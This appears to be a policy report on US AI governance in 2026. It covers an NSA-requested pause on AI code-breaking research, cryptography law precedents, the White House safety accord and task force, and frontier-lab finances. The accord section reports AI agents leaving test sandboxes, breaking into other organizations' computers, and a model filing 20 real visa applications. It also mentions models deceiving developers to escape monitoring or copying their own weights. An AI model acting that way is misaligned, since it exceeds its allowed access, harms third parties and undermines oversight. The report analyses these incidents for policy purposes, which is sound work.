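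That warning came sooner than the companies expected, according to VandeHei. The NSA told operators of military and classified networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the accompanying guidance listed several methods for operators to remove, including some that websites commonly use. But in a joint statement with two other federal offices, the NSA described no "immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) quotes a cryptography researcher who called such a warning from the agency "quite rare".

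The public thus heard that the matter was urgent but that there was no cause for alarm, and got no details to explain how both could be true. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the government and the labs then coordinated more statements to calm people.

The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI hints at a pause without mentioning one. The companies were adding safeguards to both their internal and commercial models to keep them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A lab that restricts its own staff in this way has given up at least some code-breaking research. The companies also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

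Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more accommodating. In a podcast released the next day, he called code-breaking "a huge national security issue" and said the government was right to claim the decision about "who sees what when".

On December 8 the NSA said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It did not say whether it had requested a pause. The NSA could have requested one and still believe it was not slowing AI in general, so its denial does not contradict the central claim in the press reports.

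### Models that the government reportedly held back

VandeHei also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the NSA's hidden role to "a secret regulatory regime". If that is accurate, the cryptography pause was part of a wider practice of controlling what labs build and release.

The claim is hard to assess because VandeHei gave no number, model, company or source, and "pulled back" could mean anything from a delayed launch to a withdrawn product. He might even have been counting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose withdrawal was public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) provides some support for the idea of a broader review. It reported that in early August the administration told executives of the largest developers that the government would review new models. Officials wanted to be sure that nobody could use them to make biological weapons or break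 into classified systems and the networks that control nuclear weapons.

Such a review would sometimes find a dangerous model, and keeping the details secret could prevent attackers from learning what it can do. But the executive order of June 2 described access before release as voluntary and did not create a licensing power. A developer that shelves a model because officials object has therefore probably yielded to pressure rather than a legal order. Without a published order, customers and competitors have nothing to challenge in court, and Congress cannot easily tell whether officials treat all the companies alike.

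VandeHei nonetheless approved of the government's handling of the encryption findings, calling it "smart, proactive thinking".

### The proposed rules and the law behind them

The NSA has shared draft rules with the AI companies, according to Reuters' two sources. The rules would require people in the industry who do sensitive cryptography work to hold US security clearances, let the NSA see significant code-breaking findings first, and make companies limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA intends the rules to be binding, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

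The clearance rule would have the weakest legal basis if the government imposed it on private research. Clearances control access to classified information, and the classification rules President Obama issued in 2009 cover only information that the government owns, controls or has commissioned. A theorem that Anthropic's model proves on Anthropic's computers normally falls outside these rules. The NSA could avoid this problem by contracting with each lab to have a small team do code-breaking. The results could then be classified, and the team members would need clearances, as in other secret defense work. The arrangement the Times described could easily develop into this.

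The government could also use export controls to restrict the research. The Commerce Department's rules already cover some products made for breaking encryption and the technology for developing them, so the limits on deemed exports could apply to the labs' foreign staff. The rules exempt fundamental research, which includes mathematics, but only if researchers intend to publish the results and have not accepted secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. By withholding their methods after consulting the government, the labs may have weakened their claim to the exemption.

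The government could most simply get a first look at findings through an agreement with the companies, which already report findings voluntarily. It could also try using the Defense Production Act's power to demand information, as President Biden did in 2023. A duty to notify the NSA would be easier to defend than a duty to wait for its permission, because the First Amendment makes it very difficult for the government to block publication in advance (a "prior restraint").

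OpenAI and Anthropic are already limiting what customers can do. If another company refused to do the same, the Commerce Department could send it a letter like the one that restricted Fable 5, though there would be the same doubts about whether using a model is an export. The letter would not cover American customers inside the United States. No existing law clearly allows the government to stop Americans from looking for flaws in a published algorithm, so Congress would probably have to pass one.

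### Nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which has no equivalent for cryptography, is the strongest American precedent for state control of private science. Under the act, information about how to design nuclear weapons or produce their fuel is secret from the moment anyone creates it, a principle known as "born secret". This applies even if the government does not own the information and has not classified it. The act, which Congress rewrote in 1954, also allows courts to block publication.

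The law helped keep many details of weapon design out of print for decades, but it did not preserve the American monopoly. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested a bomb in 1949. The law also barred the sharing of nuclear secrets with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb, but Britain tested its own in 1952. In the 1960s the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a bomb without access to secret documents, and they produced a credible design.

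Courts have hardly tested the principle. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

The act worked as well as it did partly because a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and possible to track. A code-breaker may need many computer chips, but chips have thousands of ordinary uses, and an efficient enough algorithm needs only a few rented ones.

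### Patent secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defense agencies can examine patent applications and have the Patent Office order an inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year and can be renewed, and the inventor can ask for compensation. More than 6,000 orders were in force in 2022, many of them on government-funded inventions.

In 1978 the Patent Office issued secrecy orders to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, and to Carl Nicolai and others, who had invented a voice scrambler. It lifted both within months after protests. In 1987 it issued an order covering work by Adi Shamir and colleagues in Israel, who were not American and had already presented their results abroad, but soon withdrew it. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers now face a similar prospect, because the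 government might classify their work so that they could no longer see it.

The orders have kept thousands of inventions secret, but they would be of little use against the labs. They apply only to people who seek patents, and a mathematical discovery is not patentable in itself. A company that keeps its method as a trade secret, or publishes it without applying for a patent, is not subject to them.

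### The NSA and the mathematicians

The NSA had few academic competitors until the 1970s, when university researchers invented forms of encryption that two strangers could use without first sharing a secret key. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that presenting such work at an international conference might break arms export rules. The agency said the employee had acted alone. Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his group's papers despite the warning.

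The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication, with the final decision left to the author. Many researchers took part, and the NSA seldom asked for changes. This is the closest precedent for giving the government a first look at AI findings, and it caused little trouble because the agency had no veto.

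During the 1990s the government regulated exports of strong encryption software as if it were a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and learned that he would need a license. He sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 in 1999 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed most of its rules in 2000, before the court ruled again. Bernstein got much of what he wanted, but the case left no binding precedent for the labs.

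The export rules delayed strong encryption abroad, which presumably helped the NSA to read foreign messages. They also led American companies to ship weakened versions of their products with 40-bit keys, which allow only about 1.1 trillion combinations. A French computer scientist broke one of these keys in eight days in 1995. In 2015, 15 years after the policy ended, researchers found that many websites still supported the export versions, and that attackers could exploit this to weaken modern connections. This exposed Americans as well as the foreigners the policy was aimed at.

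### How long a mathematical secret lasts

Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei. Foreign espionage against AI companies makes this fear reasonable. Delaying the research is also valuable because organizations need years to replace their encryption.

Michele Mosca, a mathematician in Canada, has a simple test for how urgent this is. Suppose information must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in z years. The information is in danger if

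x + y > z.

Suppose medical records must stay private for ten years and the hospital that holds them needs three years to change its systems. The records are safe only if an attack is at least 13 years away. A pause in code-breaking research helps if it delays the attack, which it does only to the extent that rivals depend on American discoveries.

The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies are free to do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Past cases offer mixed support for his view. A mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, secretly worked out the essentials of RSA in 1973, and American academics found the method independently four years later. But when IBM researchers discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers in 1974, they used it to strengthen a cipher that Americans relied on and kept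 it secret after talking to the NSA. Other researchers did not publish the method until about 1990.

A comparable secret would probably not last as long now. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within the same few months. They may not have found the same ones, but the timing suggests that any lab with a strong enough model could make such discoveries. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause and cited estimates that China's models are only 90 days behind. On those figures, the pause had already used up about two thirds of the lead. Other estimates of the gap are longer, and a general lead in AI may not mean an equal lead in code-breaking, but a pause of many months would be hard to justify as a way to stay ahead.

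The other objection is that defenders need the findings. Castro argues that restricting researchers would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Many people inside and outside the industry agree, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026). Some evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had planned to finish replacing their own encryption several years from now but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

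Most defenders, though, need only a credible warning, because they can replace an old algorithm without knowing how to break it. Cryptographers need the details, because they have to check that the replacements do not share the weakness. The companies say that the new federal standards are unaffected, but independent experts cannot confirm this without seeing the findings.

The NSA's history makes it harder for outsiders to trust such assurances. As Castro recounts, the government proposed the Clipper Chip in 1993, which encrypted communications but let officials obtain the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 exposed the NSA's secret efforts to weaken encryption, including its influence on a federal standard for generating random numbers. The standards agency later withdrew that standard. If the NSA saw every finding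 first, it could use a weakness for spying before anyone else could repair it.

The risk of theft is a better reason to guard results than to stop research. The labs have already restricted access to their findings and withheld their methods, which gives defenders time while letting a few people keep looking for weaknesses. A pause would give thieves less to steal, but the United States would also know less about what its rivals may discover. If the NSA gets to see findings first, a time limit would reduce the temptation to keep a useful weakness secret indefinitely. Patent secrecy orders, for example, require the government to decide each year whether to renew them.

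## The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

During the summer of 2026, several American developers admitted that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organizations' computers. No spy or customer had told the agents to do it. On September 29, President Trump and six company leaders signed a safety accord, and on October 4 Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force.

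### Agents that left their test environments

An AI agent is a model that can act on a computer, for example by running commands or filling in web forms. Developers test agents in a sandbox, a set of computers meant to be isolated from all others. If developers overlook a connection between the sandbox and the internet, an agent may use it to pursue its task on other people's computers.

Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered other organizations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (New Vision, 2026), an AFP story, also names Google and includes government agencies among the victims. In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts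 AI models and data for other developers.

The companies had little to gain from these admissions, which makes them easier to believe than a claim that also advertises a product. But the admissions do not show how many incidents the companies missed or did not disclose. In November, California sued OpenAI over 80 loss-of-control incidents, as Linford (2026) reported in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*. The New York Times had already reported that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

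Tucker reported that by early August the White House was discussing safety measures with the companies in secret. The secrecy had some justification, since a detailed account of how an agent got out of one sandbox could expose weaknesses in others. It also kept the measures from the public, and lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

### Six companies and four layers of control

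More than 30 people sat at the White House table on September 29, but only Trump and six executives signed the accord: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia), Elon Musk (SpaceXAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended, but neither company signed. Microsoft is developing its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

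The industry largely wrote the accord. In *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, Gold (2026) traced the idea to a conversation at a state dinner the week before, where Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg sent a draft to other executives before the meeting. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

It runs to fewer than 400 words, most of which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces. Each company promises four layers of control:

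| Layer | Who does the work | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company's developers | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways" |
| Internal checking | A separate team in the company | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| Outside audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
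| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company fixes what they find |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The accord set no penalties or timetable. Each company chooses its own auditor, and none of the four layers requires it to publish the findings. Musk joked that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

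The second and fourth layers address the failure that the Times described at OpenAI. An internal safety team is of little use if executives can ignore it, so a direct line to independent directors could help. How much it helps depends on the directors, and the accord does not require them to know anything about AI.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). No court can order a company to carry it out, and no agency can fine a company just for ignoring it. The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked AFP, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" He added that an audit will not stop incidents, but that companies cannot simply ignore a voluntary code while calls for regulation are growing.

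Other laws could make the promise partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive their customers, and it has often done so when firms broke published privacy promises. A developer that advertised its compliance with the accord but never hired an auditor might face such a suit. Shareholders can sometimes sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings, and members of a committee that receives regular safety reports would find it harder to claim they did not know about a problem.

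The administration can also punish a company without using the accord. In June it forced two of Anthropic's models offline with a letter that gave no reason. Fear of similar treatment may make companies keep their promises, but it gives them more reason to please officials than to follow the accord's terms.

The signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. More than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, wanted to move faster. Eight days before the signing, they had called for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. The United States, Britain, France, China and Russia did not join them. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

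### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force

The Force takes its name from the term that Trump has ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the risk assessment behind the company's supply-chain designation. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump promised that they would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that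 he did not say what powers the Force would have.

At its first official meeting, on October 15, the Force adopted its charter. This started a 120-day period, which would end in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the Force's leaders divided the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The president's science advisers are to report on AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account, nobody at the meeting discussed new laws or rules.

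### Twenty visa applications

The Force's first case was comparatively harmless. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October, along with several other unintended actions by its models.

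The model needed only a task and an internet connection for this, not advanced hacking skills. The difference between the practice form and the real one apparently did not stop it. A more capable model that made the same mistake with a bank's payment system could do much more damage.

The Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly. It warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". On October 16, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

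In November the Force moved from warnings to incentives, urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to the software company Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Companies have a reason not to search thoroughly for incidents if they expect a fine for every report, but agencies that forgive too much lose their means of punishing carelessness.

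By December 4, the Force had also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), *The strongest AI bills yet*. This gave the accord's third layer the timetable it had lacked. The Force still has no publicly known legal power to penalize a developer that misses the deadline.

### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which is closely modeled on it, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what the law calls systemic risk. A voluntary EU code of practice supplies detailed deadlines. The European Commission has been able to fine these companies since August 2026.

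| Arrangement | What a developer must report | To whom | How fast | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents | Federal officials, through Michael's system | "Immediately" | None set |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, in which case to an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
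| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for a first report under the code | 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

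SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The visa applications meet none of these conditions. A break-in at another company probably would not either, unless the model had also deceived its developer.

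The European definition includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. The code adds a five-day reporting limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases in which a model copies its own weights to an outside computer. Such breaches are closer to the summer's incidents. But the act regulates models on the European market, so a company could argue that it does not apply to a model still in testing. Meta, whose chief executive drafted the White House accord, had refused to sign the European code in 2025.

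The Force demands reports of many events that the laws leave out, and demands them sooner. The laws have clearer definitions and real penalties, though California's are small. If a court found that each of the 80 incidents in the state's lawsuit was a separate violation of SB 53, the maximum penalty under that law would be $80 million. By comparison, OpenAI was reportedly trying in September to raise at least $30 billion. The European maximum would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in annual sales.

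California keeps individual incident reports out of public records, but from 2027 its emergency office must publish an annual summary without company names, which gives outsiders at least a rough count. The office must also accept reports from the public, so employees and victims can report an incident that the developer has not.

### Officials who are also customers

Intelligence and defense officials are sensible people to call when an AI agent breaks into a real network. They know how hackers work, can compare a company's account with classified information, and can warn other agencies quickly. California's Office of Emergency Services has long experience with fires and earthquakes but far less with AI.

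The same officials want to use the models. The NSA, one of the agencies Clayton oversees, has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and it may hesitate to recommend withdrawing a model it relies on. Michael has a different conflict, because he has called Anthropic a danger to the military's supply chain. If the company tells him that a model escaped from a test, it gives him new evidence for that claim. Ferguson's commission has consumer protection among its main duties, but he is only one of the four officials.

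Aviation offers a better arrangement. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have reported safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for people who report promptly, unless the problem involved a crime, an accident or a deliberate violation. The system works partly because NASA is neither a regulator nor a major customer of the airlines. Hiding the identity of someone who files a report would be harder in the AI industry, which has five leading companies, but a neutral recipient could still keep the reports away from officials who negotiate contracts.

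On September 28, the day before the signing, Richards and Arrington argued for independent oversight, linking the sandbox breakouts to advanced AI's status as a strategic asset. That status strengthens their case. Developers already have commercial reasons to keep failures quiet, and a government that considers their models part of its national power has its own reasons, because both foreign rivals and foreign customers would be interested in the failures. An overseer that answered to Congress, or published its findings, would be less tempted to protect either side. It would still need security clearances and people who understand frontier models, most of whom work for the companies it would examine.

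### OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law

OpenAI had proposed a more formal system on June 2, before the Hugging Face breach. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) said the world needs "more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress to require incident reports, annual outside audits, whistleblower protection and enforceable consequences for breaking the rules. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Once this system was in place, federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

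The blueprint limits incident reports to "deployed models". The summer's best-known incidents involved models in testing, so OpenAI's proposed reporting requirement might not have covered its own agents' breach of Hugging Face. Periodic outside assessments would cover models a company uses internally, but yearly assessments can't replace prompt incident reports.

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the proposal line by line (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Khan's main worry was that if Congress acted on everything at once, it would cancel SB 53 before anything could replace it. Congress can cancel state laws in a single sentence, but the government needs years to develop tests for loss of control and train people to run them.

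Khan argued that defining an incident matters more than requiring companies to report one. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, but four years later the government still had not settled what companies must report. Khan wanted a defined threshold, a deadline, a named recipient and rules on confidentiality. The Force has supplied a recipient and something like a deadline. But "other issues" could include almost anything, so a company cannot know in advance which small failures it will be faulted for reporting late.

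Khan also objected that CAISI's evaluation would be weakest when the center was busiest. If it could finish ten evaluations by the deadline and developers submitted 14 models, four would go on sale without a complete evaluation, and the developers would have done nothing wrong. Khan suggested a limited extension instead of automatic permission. OpenAI's proposal denied CAISI a veto because OpenAI did not want a single institutional gatekeeper, and Khan accepted that this protects a legitimate value. But a fine or a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse a release.

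Khan's comments on auditors apply to the accord. An auditor whom the developer hires and pays has a reason to please it, and the usual remedies are to rotate auditors or let someone else choose them. Few people are qualified to audit frontier AI. There are about five leading labs to examine, and Khan thought government assessors might be quicker to organize and more independent. The Force instead expects every frontier developer to find a private auditor by the end of December. A developer can sign a contract by then, but the auditor may have no agreed standard to audit against.

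Members of Congress have since proposed three versions of a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring a license before release, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and the third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a draft from three House members. None of them would override stronger state laws, so they avoid the gap that Khan feared. California may soon have more such laws. Its proposals in November included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for the labs, according to Hashim and colleagues.

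## Public money, state shareholdings and proposals to nationalize

Frontier developers agree to pay for chips and data centers years before they know what they will earn from them, and some have looked to the government for help with the cost. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the federal government guarantee the company's borrowing, then withdrew the idea within hours. By June 2026 President Trump had expressed interest in public shareholdings in the leading labs, and a draft Senate bill mentioned nationalization.

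### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts in the fall of 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, but made an operating loss of $567 million, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company mainly blamed the high price of computing power rented on short contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares, and it had to record a loss as the notes became more valuable.

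Anthropic's spending commitments are a bigger concern than that loss. They total $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this falls due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At the third-quarter rate, covering the $895.4 billion would take all of Anthropic's revenue for about 13 years.

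Anthropic can easily pay next year's share. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. In November it raised another $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The later payments depend on revenue growth. Revenue rose 47 percent between the second and third quarters, and another year at that pace would take it to about $79 billion a quarter. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic could not pay its suppliers without raising much more money.

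OpenAI's finances are weaker. In the third quarter it had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). In February the company told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on computing. By July it had raised that figure to $856 billion, although it had lowered its forecast for cash burn to $278 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

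Private investors have so far been willing to pay. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion in new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank, enough to cover about two and a half years of losses at the third-quarter rate. In November OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The two companies clearly need outside money, but these sums are poor evidence that it has to come from governments.

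However, a contract to rent a data center runs for years, and investors can change their minds in that time. Some investors, including Nvidia and Amazon, are also suppliers. If either developer collapsed, Amazon would lose a customer as well as an investment, and might be left with data centers it had built for that customer. The government might then face pressure to rescue a developer to protect other companies.

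### The backstop remark

On November 5, 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped to pay for chips with help from banks, private equity firms and perhaps the government. Asked what the government could do, she mentioned "the backstop, the guarantee, that allows the financing to happen". A backstop is a government promise to cover losses or repay loans if a company cannot. She said it would make borrowing cheaper and let OpenAI borrow more for each dollar of its own money.

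That evening Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments, and that her use of the word had muddied her point. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, responded the next day on X that "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. But he wanted to make permits and power generation easier to get.

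Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also denied wanting guarantees for the company's data centers, and wrote that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He acknowledged discussing loan guarantees for American chip factories. But on a podcast released the same week, he had predicted that AI would grow so large that the government would become its "insurer of last resort".

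OpenAI had already asked for another kind of help in an October 27 letter to the White House science office. It wanted Congress to extend a 35 percent tax credit for companies that build chip factories to AI data centers, server makers and manufacturers of electrical grid equipment. OpenAI also recommended grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers.

The credit would be worth $3.5 billion for a $10 billion data center that fully qualified. The public would bear that cost even if the project succeeded, whereas a guarantee costs money only if the borrower fails. The tax request was therefore arguably larger than the guarantee request that caused the uproar.

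Altman's distinction between factories and data centers makes some sense under Ding and Dafoe's formula. A domestic chip factory makes every American buyer less dependent on Taiwan, a benefit its owner cannot charge for. Most of the value of a data center serving OpenAI's own customers goes to OpenAI and its landlord. But the letter also asked for credits for data centers, so Altman's denial covered less than it seemed to.

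The AI Now Institute had warned months earlier that the arms race with China was making AI firms "not just too big, but too strategically important, to fail". It also cited a report that OpenAI had threatened to move its business abroad if Washington did not support it enough. Sacks's reply is the best answer to such a threat, because a company with four domestic competitors is hard to call irreplaceable. If such a company went bankrupt, the government could block foreign buyers from acquiring its models and let an American competitor take over its staff and chips, without rescuing its shareholders.

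### What a guarantee costs

Suppose a developer wants to borrow $10 billion for a year to buy chips. It has a 5 percent chance of going bankrupt, in which case the lender would recover $4 billion by selling the chips. The lender could earn 4 percent on government bonds with no risk, so it wants to receive $10.4 billion on average. That requires an interest rate of about 7.4 percent:

0.95 × $10.74 billion + 0.05 × $4 billion = $10.4 billion

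If the government guarantees the whole loan, the lender cannot lose and will accept 4 percent, which saves the developer about $337 million in interest. Taxpayers will probably pay nothing, but if the developer fails, they owe the lender the missing $6.4 billion. Their average cost is 5 percent of that, or $320 million. The developer's average saving is also $320 million, since it would have paid the higher interest only if it survived. The whole saving comes from moving the risk to taxpayers, because the guarantee does not make the project safer.

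A government could charge the developer a $320 million fee so that taxpayers would break even on average. But nobody has much experience with the bankruptcy of frontier AI companies, so the true risk might be 2 percent or 15 percent. Several borrowers could also fail together if demand for AI fell, and the chips would then fetch much less than $4 billion because many owners would be selling at once.

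The larger loans that Friar mentioned create a different problem, because they would make riskier projects more attractive to shareholders. A lender that might provide $6 billion of the $10 billion without a guarantee might provide $9 billion with one. The shareholders would then have only $1 billion to lose instead of $4 billion, but would still keep all the profits.

The Energy Department's loans to new industries have had uneven results. Taxpayers lost about $500 million on a loan guarantee for Solyndra, a solar panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011. Tesla repaid its $465 million loan early, in 2013, and taxpayers received the interest but no share of the company's later rise in value. The government got a better deal when it guaranteed loans for the carmaker Chrysler in 1980. It received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and sold them for $311 million after Chrysler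 recovered.

### Whether AI should be critical infrastructure

The government can also help companies with security without financing them. In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the government to declare AI a critical infrastructure sector (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Sixteen sectors already have this status, which does not bring loans or guarantees. Their members can receive free help in responding to attacks and staying in operation, as well as security software and warnings about current threats.

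Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov's proposed sector would include model weights, data centers, specialized chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. They argue that many public and private services rely on a handful of models, so one attack could spread through several industries. Data centers also face physical danger. Iranian drones struck some of Amazon's in the year before the proposal appeared.

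The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and The Cipher Brief also want the designation. Kelly and Maksimov chose CISA as the lead agency because it already manages eight sectors and is used to working across industries. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that frontier models would eventually be covered, perhaps as part of the existing information technology sector. But he expected agencies to fight over who would lead, and noted that the space and cloud computing industries had asked for the same status.

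CISA seems to be losing that fight. In November the White House's AI task force did not include it, and experts warned that the group might struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). The president can add a sector without a new law, but the administration had not announced a decision on AI by early December.

The argument that companies underspend on security supports the designation better than it supports a loan guarantee, because the designation would pay for protection that benefits outsiders. The designation need not lead to a bailout, since financial services are already a critical sector and the government still lets small banks fail. But it would give a company in trouble another official document to cite when asking for a rescue.

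### The Intel stake and the proposal of June 2026

In early June 2026 Trump expressed interest in the public owning part of the leading AI labs, according to The Cairo Review, which calls this an "apparent proposal". He had not set out how large the stakes would be or how the government would pay for them.

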